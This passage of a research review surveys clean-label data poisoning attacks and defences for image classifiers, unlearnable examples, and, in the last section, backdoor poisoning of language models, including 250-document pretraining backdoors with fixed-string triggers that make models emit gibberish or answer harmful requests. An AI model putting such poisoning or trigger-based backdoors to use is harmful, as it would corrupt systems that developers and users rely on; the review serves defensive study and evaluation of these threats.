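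Checking labels does not catch these attacks, because the labels are correct. A checker would have to notice the altered pixels, and the attacker typically changes each one by no more than 8 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of these subtle clean-label poisons. Missed poisons can also contaminate the clean reference sample that some defences need. In the same experiments, a detector that relies on 100 trusted images did worse than its random baseline once a single poison got into the sample.

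### Why feature collision fails when the whole network retrains

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision. The attacker starts from an ordinary image $b$ (a speed-limit sign), picks a target $t$ (the stop sign) and computes the poison

$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2,$$

where $f$ gives the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target. The second keeps the poison looking like the original image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

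Suppose the company downloads a network and trains only its last layer. To fit the poison's label, training has to move the class boundary until the poison is on the speed-limit side. The target has almost the same features, so it ends up on that side too. Training doesn't correct this error because the target isn't in the training data.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a frozen network that had to tell dogs from fish. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, each with a different target and a single poison among about 1,800 training images. Average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They point out that the task was unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

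If the company retrains all the layers, $f$ changes. The network can then fit the poison by adjusting its early layers until the poison's features are back among those of the other speed-limit signs, which leaves the boundary and the target where they were. The poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average in the frozen network, but hardly moved it with full retraining. Shafahi and colleagues got success rates of up to 60% by using 50 poisons and blending a faint copy of the target into each, but they started from a network that had already learned the task.

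### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also fails if the attacker doesn't know which network the company will use, because two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore proposed Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons. A linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class must also put every point between them, including the target, in that class.

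Convex Polytope stops as soon as the target is just inside the group, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, place it at the centre instead. With $k$ poisons $p_j$ and $m$ substitute networks with features $\phi_i$, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(t)-\frac1k\sum_{j}\phi_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(t)\|^2}.$$

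This is also much faster to compute, because the attacker no longer has to search for the best weighting of the poisons. Computing ten poisons took seven minutes instead of 603. When the company fine-tuned the whole network, the success rate was on average 26.75% higher than with Convex Polytope.

Aghakhani and colleagues also computed poisons from several photographs of the same object. The attack worked on 49.6% of new photographs of that object, without extra poisons. This partly addresses the 2022 survey's complaint that researchers measure success on the same image they used to make the poisons.

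Models trained from scratch are harder to attack with Bullseye Polytope, because there is no existing set of features to aim at. In a benchmark that Aghakhani and colleagues cite, the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 44% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. Training from scratch therefore isn't a reliable protection.

### Poisons that steer training itself

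*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) returned to the bilevel problem. Simulating the company's whole training run takes too much computation, so the attacker simulates only two steps at a time, checks how those steps change the prediction for the target and adjusts the poisons. The attacker does this on 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarts them from new random values, so the poisons don't depend on one network or one moment in training.

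When poisons made up 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images), MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time against networks trained from scratch, depending on the classes and the type of network. Feature collision succeeded 0% of the time at every share of poisoned data tested. Computing the 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that doesn't disclose how it trains its models. The attack succeeded there more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

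Gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*, needs only one trained network. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. If the attacker could insert the stop sign with the label "speed limit", its gradient $g_t$ would push the network towards the desired mistake. Inserting it would require a wrong label, so the attacker alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient $g_p$ points the same way, by minimising

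$$1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

This is 0 if the gradients point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, so retraining the early layers no longer defends against the attack.

Geiping and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) trained from scratch. Each attack could poison 1% of the training data and change each pixel value by at most 16. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. Attacks using the objectives of Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs succeeded 3.75% and 1.25% of the time, respectively.

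On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with poisons that made up 0.05% of the data and a pixel limit of 8. That figure comes from ten targets, with one training run each. Computing the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

The attack is weaker if the company uses a different type of network from the one used to make the poisons. On a benchmark with a pixel limit of 8, poisons made with ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that network but 8% on VGG11. Using six networks of three types to make the poisons raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%.

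### Backdoors with correct labels

The simplest clean-label backdoor adds a trigger, such as a yellow square, to some correctly labelled training images of speed-limit signs. The network gains little from learning the square, because the sign already gives the right answer. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of backdoor with a small patch on CIFAR-10. The backdoor worked 57% of the time when the patch was on 10% of the target class's training images, and 100% of the time when it was on all of them.

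Label-consistent attacks, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2018, make the network rely more on the square. Before adding it, the attacker slightly distorts each sign so that its normal features are harder to learn. The Hidden Trigger attack uses feature collision instead. On the benchmark Geiping and colleagues used, where networks are trained from scratch, both attacks succeeded only 0–4% of the time.

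Narcissus avoids this weakness. The attacker trains a substitute network on images from the target class and public images of other things, then computes a single faint pattern that strongly pushes the network towards assigning any image to that class. The attacker adds this pattern to some of the class's training images and later to the input. In Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 91% of the time with 500 poisoned images. Wicked Oddities, a 2025 attack, uses ordinary triggers but selects the images in the target class that will make the most effective poisons.

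Souri and colleagues combined gradient matching with a hidden patch. The attacker aligns the gradients of the poisons with those of patched images that carry the attacker's label, so the patch never appears in the training data. The attack works on networks trained from scratch. The 2022 survey found only one defence against this bilevel patch attack, a robust training method. Defences against ordinary gradient matching might also help, since the poisons work in much the same way, but the patch has to succeed on many images instead of one.

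### Filtering by neighbours and by gradients

In a feature-collision attack, the poisons are labelled "speed limit" but have features like those of stop signs. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses this mismatch to detect poisons. For each training image, the defender finds the $k$ images with the most similar features and removes the image if its label differs from the most common label among them.

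The filter can miss poisons if $k$ is too small. Suppose ten poisons sit close together among the stop signs. If $k$ is 5, each poison's nearest neighbours may all be other poisons with the same label, so the filter keeps it. If $k$ is 50, at least 40 of the neighbours are other images, mostly stop signs, and they outvote the poisons.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that neighbour voting with a large enough $k$ stops Bullseye Polytope completely, but the defender has to remove 5% of the data to eliminate poisons that make up 1%. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, has to discard 10%. Neighbour voting also fails if the poisons outnumber the examples of the target's real class, or if the target belongs to none of the classes.

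The filter may be less effective against poisons that don't resemble the target. Huang and colleagues suspected that neighbour tests would have this problem with MetaPoison, because they found that its poisons were not close to the target in the network's features. Geiping and colleagues tested a related outlier filter on a class of 5,000 images, 2,000 of which were gradient-matching poisons. It removed 500 images, including 248 poisons. Removing 500 at random would have caught about 200.

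EPIC (Yang and colleagues, 2022) groups training examples by their gradients, the direction in which each pushes the network, instead of by their features. During training, it repeatedly drops examples with no close neighbours. The premise is that only some of the poisons do the damage and that these tend to be isolated. EPIC needs no trusted data, but it also discards unusual clean images.

### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

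SAGE, which Han and colleagues presented in 2026, assumes that an expert has already confirmed a few poisons. The defender trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar features to images of the same class. The defender then compares every training image $x$ with a small set $G$ of verified examples:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s(x,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s(x,j)}}.$$

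Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of the features, $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples dominate. The defender removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

By default, $G$ contains two poisons and 20 clean images (two from each class). Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to every clean example. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.8, it scores 0.67 and the defender removes it. If that similarity is 0.7, it scores 0.42 and the defender keeps it.

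Han and colleagues compared SAGE with other filters on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over 20 targets, with 500 poisons and a pixel limit of 16. They fine-tuned a network in the Bullseye Polytope tests and trained one from scratch in the gradient-matching tests.

| Defence | Bullseye: images removed | Bullseye: poisons among them | Bullseye: attack success | Gradient matching: images removed | Gradient matching: poisons among them | Gradient matching: attack success | Gradient matching: clean accuracy |
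|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 363 | 176 | 0% | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Metasift | 1,000 | 84 | 35% | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 9,237 | 481 | 15% | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 832 | 496 | 0% | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |

SAGE found nearly all the poisons and discarded less than 2% of the data. It was also fast, taking about half an hour to train the feature network and four minutes to check 50,000 images.

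The other filters gave strange results against gradient matching. EPIC removed 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poisons, so it was less likely to discard a poison than a clean image. Metasift removed about a tenth of the poisons, yet attack success fell from 95% to 40%. A few poisons may cause most of the attack's success, as Yang and colleagues believe.

But the fall in attack success may have another explanation. Deep k-NN removed fewer than 0.5% of the images, which should barely affect the network, yet accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. The defended and undefended networks probably also differed in how they were trained, which may have weakened the attack too. The number of poisons removed is therefore better evidence for SAGE here than the fall in attack success.

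SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Each attack in the next table poisoned 10% of one class. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images, so the network can fit little except the poisoned images. FLARE checks every layer for unusual activations.

| Attack success | No defence | SAGE | Activation Clustering | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
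| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Wicked Oddities, Blended trigger | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| **Range of clean accuracy** | 94.5–95.2% | 92.8–94.9% | 90.2–94.7% | 91.5–94.8% | 45.9–55.1% |

SAGE offered the best compromise against the three Wicked Oddities attacks, because FLARE made the network unusable. But the backdoors still worked 27–46% of the time after SAGE, which is far from harmless. Narcissus was easier to remove than expected from Abad and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100. Activation Clustering, an old method, worked better against it than SAGE, though it lowered accuracy by a few points.

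Getting the 22 verified examples also takes more work than checking 22 images. If 1% of the images are poisons, an expert who checks images at random has to look at about 200 to find two, and many more if most poisons escape notice. SAGE therefore makes most sense after an incident, when an investigation has already identified some of the poisons. The clean examples need to cover every class, because when Han and colleagues chose them at random, SAGE wrongly removed several times as many clean images.

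### Blending, noise and self-made poisons

Other defences leave the poisons in the data and change how the network learns. Borgnia and colleagues tested strong augmentation, which alters the training images more drastically than the usual crops and flips:

- Mixup averages two or more images and their labels.
- Cutout blanks out a random part of each image.
- CutMix fills that part with a piece of another image and mixes the labels in proportion.
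- MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one the network finds hardest.

A targeted attack has to create a small region around one image where the network gives the wrong answer. Averaging images and labels makes this harder because the network's predictions then change more gradually between examples.

Borgnia and colleagues compared these methods with DP-SGD, a differentially private training method that limits each example's gradient and adds random noise to it. They tested the defences against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a pixel limit of 16. In the adaptive version, the attacker computed the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation as the company's.

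| Defence | Attack success | Attack success, adaptive | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The paper's title claims no loss of accuracy, which is roughly true of two-image mixup, CutMix and cutout, but the adaptive attack succeeded at least 60% of the time against each of them. MaxUp was the only method that kept the adaptive attack's success rate below 40%, and it lowered accuracy by six points. DP-SGD lowered accuracy by more than ten points and stopped fewer adaptive attacks than MaxUp. The adaptive attack did worse than the basic one against CutMix, which suggests that a more careful attacker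 could succeed more often than these figures show.

Augmentation worked better against the simple patch backdoor. When 10% of the class carried the patch, CutMix reduced attack success from 57% to 23%, probably because it often cuts the patch apart, and it slightly improved accuracy. Mixup only reduced attack success to 42%.

A defender can also add noise to the images instead of the gradients. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) compute the largest change to each image that leaves the network's prediction intact, then add both that change and random noise to the image. This is meant to disrupt the attacker's much more precise changes while still letting the network recognise what the image shows.

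In 2021, Geiping and several of the same co-authors proposed that the defender compute new poisons against the current network throughout training, mix them into the data and teach the network to classify the would-be targets correctly anyway. They report that this withstands adaptive attacks and loses less accuracy than DP-SGD, but it slows training because the defender has to keep running an attack.

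### Adaptive attacks and larger datasets

Han and colleagues didn't adapt the attacks to SAGE or to any of the filters they compared it with. They argue that an attacker would not know which examples the expert will verify. But SAGE relies on the remaining poisons resembling the verified ones, so an attacker could make the poisons more varied. Each poison would probably do less damage, but nobody knows how much less. Geiping and colleagues' experiments show how easily an attacker can adjust to a change in training. Ordinary crops and flips during training reduced the success of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same crops and flips while computing the poisons brought it back to 91%.

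There is little evidence from larger datasets. Borgnia and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet, where, without a defence, it succeeded against 30% of targets. SAGE found only half the poisons but reduced success to 10%. Deep k-NN reduced it to 20% but lost almost six points of accuracy, and EPIC made no difference. The test used 20 targets, so the drop from 30% to 10% represents only four attacks.

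Tiny ImageNet is small compared with ImageNet, on which gradient matching works by poisoning 0.05% of the data. If a defence removed 40% of the images, as EPIC did on CIFAR-10, a company that had paid to collect over a million photographs would lose over 400,000 of them. Geiping and colleagues expect DP-SGD to be even harder to use on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where pushing attack success below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

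### Some targets are much easier than others

Nearly all of these success rates are averages over a few randomly chosen targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much success varies between targets. They used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, tried to get each photograph misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and repeated every attack eight times.

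The 900 attacks had an average success rate of 79%. About 59% of them worked every time, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time. An attacker who can target any stop sign would choose an easy one, but one who needs a particular image, such as an X-ray of their own luggage, may be stuck with a hard target.

Xu and colleagues predict how hard a target is to attack using only clean networks. They train these networks from 100 random starting points for 40 passes through the data and record how often each one classifies the target correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a car photograph that the clean networks classified correctly 99.9% of the time, and 90% of the time on one they classified correctly 68% of the time. For planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified photographs and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistently classified.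 Raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% didn't close the gap, increasing success on ten hard targets only from 64% to 73%.

A second measure, the poisoning distance, also accounts for the class the attacker wants. It is the smallest single step along the gradient that makes a clean network assign the target to that class, so computing it requires only the network's weights. For eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the distance was larger for the hardest wrong label than for the easiest.

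Both measures are rough. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, the correlation between consistent classification and attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. The first measure failed on Tiny ImageNet, where the targets it predicted would be easy to poison were the hardest in three of four tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to undertrained networks, since each class has only 500 images.

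They recommend that researchers report an attack's success on the hardest targets, which is a sensible way to test a claim that the attack is powerful. The easiest targets are a more demanding test of a defence, because a filter that protects only the images that were hard to poison anyway could still look good on average. Small samples make this problem worse, since even a defence with no failures in 20 random trials could have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

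Xu and colleagues also suggest that companies find their most vulnerable images in advance and protect them with manual checks or by comparing several networks' outputs. This could work for a face-recognition system with a fixed list of users. The street-sign company can't do it for most of its inputs, because it doesn't have the photographs its customers' cameras will take.

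## Is there still no defence against small changes spread over the whole training set?

No, researchers have now tested several defences against indiscriminate clean-label attacks, in which the attacker slightly alters most or all of the training images and leaves every label correct. The 2022 survey found none, but Tao, Feng and colleagues had already tested one in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), and other researchers have since added more. The best-studied method recovers most of the lost accuracy on small images, but it may not be worth using on large ones.

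### Noise that predicts the label

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, showed that such attacks can work on deep networks. They trained a second network, the generator, to produce a faint noise pattern for each training image:

1. Add the generator's noise to the images and train an imaginary victim on them.
2. Go back over the victim's training steps and adjust the generator so that each step would leave the victim worse at classifying clean images.
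3. Restart the victim from random values and repeat, 500 times in all.

A network trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images classified 28.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 77.3% for one trained on the originals. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.25%, far worse than guessing. The noise also lowered the accuracy of random forests and support vector machines, although Feng and colleagues had computed it against a neural network.

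The noise works because the network can predict the label from it more easily than from the content of the picture. Suppose every stop sign in the street-sign company's dataset carries one faint speckle and every speed-limit sign carries another. The network can fit all its training data using the speckles, so it learns little about signs. It then fails on photographs from customers' cameras, which have no speckles. This is almost a backdoor in reverse, since the model fails when the pattern is missing.

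Feng and colleagues found early evidence for this explanation. When they gave their poisoned networks only the noise for each test image, the networks still predicted the right label 95% of the time on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) credits Yu and colleagues (2022) with the general account, in which the attacker plants imperceptible shortcuts.

The shortcut can be simple. Tao and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class its own random pattern, which took about six seconds to generate, compared with five days for Feng and colleagues' noise. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 10.1%, about what random guessing would give. One type of network, DenseNet-121, resisted this attack in a related test, so networks may differ in how readily they learn the shortcut.

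A company could easily miss the problem if it sets aside some of the altered photographs for testing. Those photographs have the speckles too, so the network would probably do well on them. The company needs to test the network on clean photographs to see the damage.

### Features of the wrong class

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) presents a stronger attack that avoids the bilevel problem. The attacker trains a network on clean images, then alters each training image until the network misclassifies it. For example, the attacker alters an image of a stop sign until the network classifies it as a speed-limit sign, but keeps the label "stop sign". A new network trained on these images learns to associate the faint features of speed-limit signs with the label "stop sign", so it later misclassifies clean images of speed-limit signs.

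This attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 6.3% accuracy when each pixel could change by at most 8. The network fitted the altered training images almost perfectly, but classified only 6.2% of the original versions correctly. On ImageNet, a limit of 4 was enough to reduce accuracy from 66.6% to 3.6%, provided the attacker pushed each class towards a different wrong class.

The altered images still contain useful information. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled them with the wrong classes the first network had assigned them, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. A victim can't use this as a defence, because finding those classes requires the attacker's network or the clean data.

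### When the poisoner owns the data

The same technique became popular for stopping others from training on one's data. Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced the name "unlearnable examples" for it in 2021. They adjust the noise to minimise a network's training error, which leaves the network little to learn from the image itself. Other researchers call such methods availability attacks or delusive attacks.

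Here the "attacker" owns the data, and is perhaps a photographer or a social media company, while the "defence" is a way for someone else to train on the data anyway. A better defence can be good or bad, depending on who uses it. The street-sign company might need one against a saboteur, but a firm that scrapes faces without permission could use the same method.

Owners also have to protect their images before releasing them. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) points out that they can't change the images afterwards. Someone who downloads the images can wait for a better countermeasure, so protection that works today may not last.

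### How adversarial training removes the shortcut

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for the small change to each image that most confuses the current network, and train the network to classify the changed image correctly. They normally use this against evasion attacks, but Tao and colleagues realised that it should also help against small changes spread over the training set. If the attacker changed each pixel by at most 8, the original image is within 8 of the poisoned one, so a network that correctly classifies every image within that distance of the poisoned one also classifies the original correctly.

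They express this as

$$R(f,\mathcal{D}) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}),$$

where the left side is the network's average loss on clean data and the right side is its average worst-case loss around the poisoned data. The trainer can measure and reduce the right side without seeing a clean image. The formula doesn't promise high accuracy, because the worst-case loss may itself remain large, and it applies only if the trainer searches at least as far as the attacker moved the pixels.

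Tao and colleagues also use a simplified model to show why adversarial training lowers accuracy. Each example has one strong feature, which averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and many weak features, which average +0.01 or −0.01. All have a standard deviation of 1. With 40,000 weak features (an illustrative number), the best classifier is right 98.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 to reverse its relationship to the class, the best classifier for the poisoned data is right on only 9% of clean examples. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and ignores the weak ones, because a shift of 0.02 can reverse them. This classifier is right 84% of the time.

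Adversarial training also helped on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under Feng and colleagues' attack from 15.8% to 82.8%. Even with clean training data, it reached only 85.2%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, so most of the remaining loss came from the defence rather than the poison. Training with random noise of the same size reached just 17.1%, which suggests that searching for the most harmful changes is essential. Tao and colleagues warn that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

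Fowl and colleagues tested seven defences against their own attack. Adversarial training reached 83.0% accuracy, while none of the others exceeded 25%. DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients, reached 24.6%, mixup 15.9% and Gaussian smoothing, a form of blurring, 11.9%. Several of these methods had helped against targeted poisons, but they do much less when the same misleading signal is present throughout the dataset.

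Cinà and colleagues' count of zero was therefore already out of date. Feng and colleagues' attack is one of the three in the row with no defences, so Tao and colleagues' paper belonged in that row, under robust training, but Cinà and colleagues don't cite it. They cite *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, but in a discussion of how poisoning relates to evasion, not in the grid. The different names for the attack may have made the defence easy to overlook.

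### How far the trainer has to search

Under the formula, the search should be as large as the attacker's changes, but a smaller one often works better in practice. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) tested several search limits on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after training on the original data, on data with Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, and on adversarial poisons.

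| Training data | Ordinary training | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 6 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| Adversarial poisons | 11.2% | 22.5% | 88.1% | 85.5% | 82.7% |

With a limit of 4, the network trained on adversarial poisons came within seven points of the accuracy of one trained normally on clean data. A limit of 2 was too small for either attack. The trainer would need some clean photographs to find the best setting, since accuracy on poisoned ones could be misleading.

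Data owners have responded with noise designed to survive adversarial training, such as Robust Error-Minimizing noise (REM), which is computed against an adversarially trained network. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, REM and a later method, SEM, work only if the trainer's limit is less than half the owner's. Another method, ENTF, works only against large limits. A trainer who tries several limits could therefore get around any of these methods. The paper's own method, MI-UE, held accuracy down to 45.6% at one of the limits tested, so adversarial training doesn't defeat all such noise.

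*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its altered images, 21.5 points below the accuracy from training on the originals, and calls the resulting model largely unusable. That description seems too strong, because some of the gap probably comes from adversarial training itself, and a model with 74.5% accuracy could still be valuable to someone who has no other data.

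### Cleaning the images before training

Adversarial training is slow. Other countermeasures try to remove the noise before training. Image Shortcut Squeezing (2023) converts the images to greyscale or compresses them as JPEGs. Greyscale removes patterns that depend on colour, and compression discards fine detail that people barely notice. Both take little computation, but greyscale also removes colour that a model might need, for example to recognise street signs.

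Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image, then uses a generative model to reconstruct a natural-looking version, ideally without the shortcut. A related approach uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the image. Strict enough compression should remove the faint pattern but keep the sign. UEraser leaves the dataset unchanged and, during training, applies strong augmentations chosen to be difficult for the network. Because a method that removes one kind of noise may leave another intact, it is useful that the benchmark APBench compares availability attacks and countermeasures under the same conditions.

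*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) tested JPEG compression, adversarial training, UEraser, mixup and cutout as countermeasures. It argues that adversarial poisons like those of Fowl and colleagues aren't truly unlearnable, because they steer training in the wrong direction instead of leaving the network with nothing to learn. The countermeasures, according to the paper, disrupt the misleading pattern. This fits the relabelling experiment, which showed that the images contained plenty of useful information.

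Pretraining may be another way to overcome the noise. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies it as a weakness of unlearnable examples. A plausible reason is that a pretrained network already recognises shapes and textures, so it relies less on a shortcut. Most of the experiments above used networks trained from scratch, but the street-sign company might well start from a pretrained one.

Researchers are still working on both attacks and defences. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey that treats this kind of noise as protection, lists new versions for faces and for models that learn from images and text together, as well as Armor, which is meant to withstand data augmentation. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) cites others for video, 3D point clouds and image segmentation. The countermeasures tested on CIFAR-10 may not work against all of these.

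### When only part of the data is altered

Cinà and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an attack to require control of nearly the whole training set, and they are not surprised that an attacker with that much control succeeds.

The objection is sound if the aim is sabotage. Fowl and colleagues mixed altered and unaltered images, then compared a network trained on the mixture with one trained on the unaltered images alone:

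| Share of images altered | CIFAR-10: mixture | CIFAR-10: unaltered only | ImageNet: mixture | ImageNet: unaltered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 85.3% | 82.3% | 47.8% | 45.2% |

A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data reached 94.6% accuracy. Altering half of the training images lowered this by about two points, and altering 90% lowered it to 85.3%. An attacker who contributes 1% of the street-sign photographs would have almost no effect on accuracy this way.

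The same results are much better for a data owner, who wants to make the altered images useless for training rather than ruin the model. The two columns for each dataset are close, so adding those images helped the trainer very little and sometimes did slight harm. Full control is also a realistic assumption for an owner who releases a complete dataset, the case Feng and colleagues had in mind.

Given these mixed results, adversarial training may not justify the loss of accuracy it causes. Fowl and colleagues cite an ImageNet network whose accuracy fell from 76.1% to 47.9% with adversarial training, even on clean data. A smaller network with ordinary training did about as well when 90% of its images were altered. A company with a modest supply of clean photographs might therefore do better with ordinary training, even though the altered ones would add little.

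An attack's effect can depend on how much of one class is altered rather than how much of the whole dataset. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and the network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Someone who already has many unaltered photographs online would probably get weaker protection, because a scraper could train on those.

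## Does the same imbalance appear in language models?

The same imbalance largely appears in language models. A language model learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, which an attacker can poison just as they can poison photographs. Researchers have mostly studied backdoors triggered by a fixed string, and several detectors depend on the trigger being one. However, a string is harder to reconstruct than an image trigger such as a yellow square, and one newer method works about as well when the trigger is a topic as when it is a string. Poisoning that changes a model's preferences without any trigger seems hardest to filter out.

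### Triggers in text

The triggers correspond roughly to those in images:

| Trigger in text | Counterpart in images | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Patch | The made-up word "BadMagic"; the abbreviation "pls" |
| Style or sentence structure | Functional trigger | A request in the style of the Bible, or in Gen Z slang |
| Topic, person, date or situation | Semantic trigger | Any mention of Joe Biden; the user's city |
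| None | None | A lasting preference for one country |

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists tokens, sentences and writing styles alongside visual patterns. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers that attackers could hardly put in a photograph, such as a user connecting from Reykjavik or a certain range of internet addresses.

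Some triggers fit more than one row. The phrase "the year is 2027" is a fixed string if the backdoor needs those exact words, but a semantic trigger if the model responds to any sign that the year is 2027. The terms also vary between papers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed strings "syntactic" triggers, a word other researchers reserve for triggers based on sentence structure.

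Most training text has no class labels. When developers train a model on questions and answers, the answer serves as the label, so the closest equivalent to a clean-label attack is a poisoned dataset in which every answer looks acceptable.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They aimed to make the models write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

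The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison enough to stop the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model, or about one token in 620,000.

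The same pattern appeared in two other experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German after the trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

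These experiments tested only fixed-string triggers and simple behaviours. It is also unclear whether the backdoors would remain in a finished product. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the post-training they did try. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

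### Does later training remove a backdoor?

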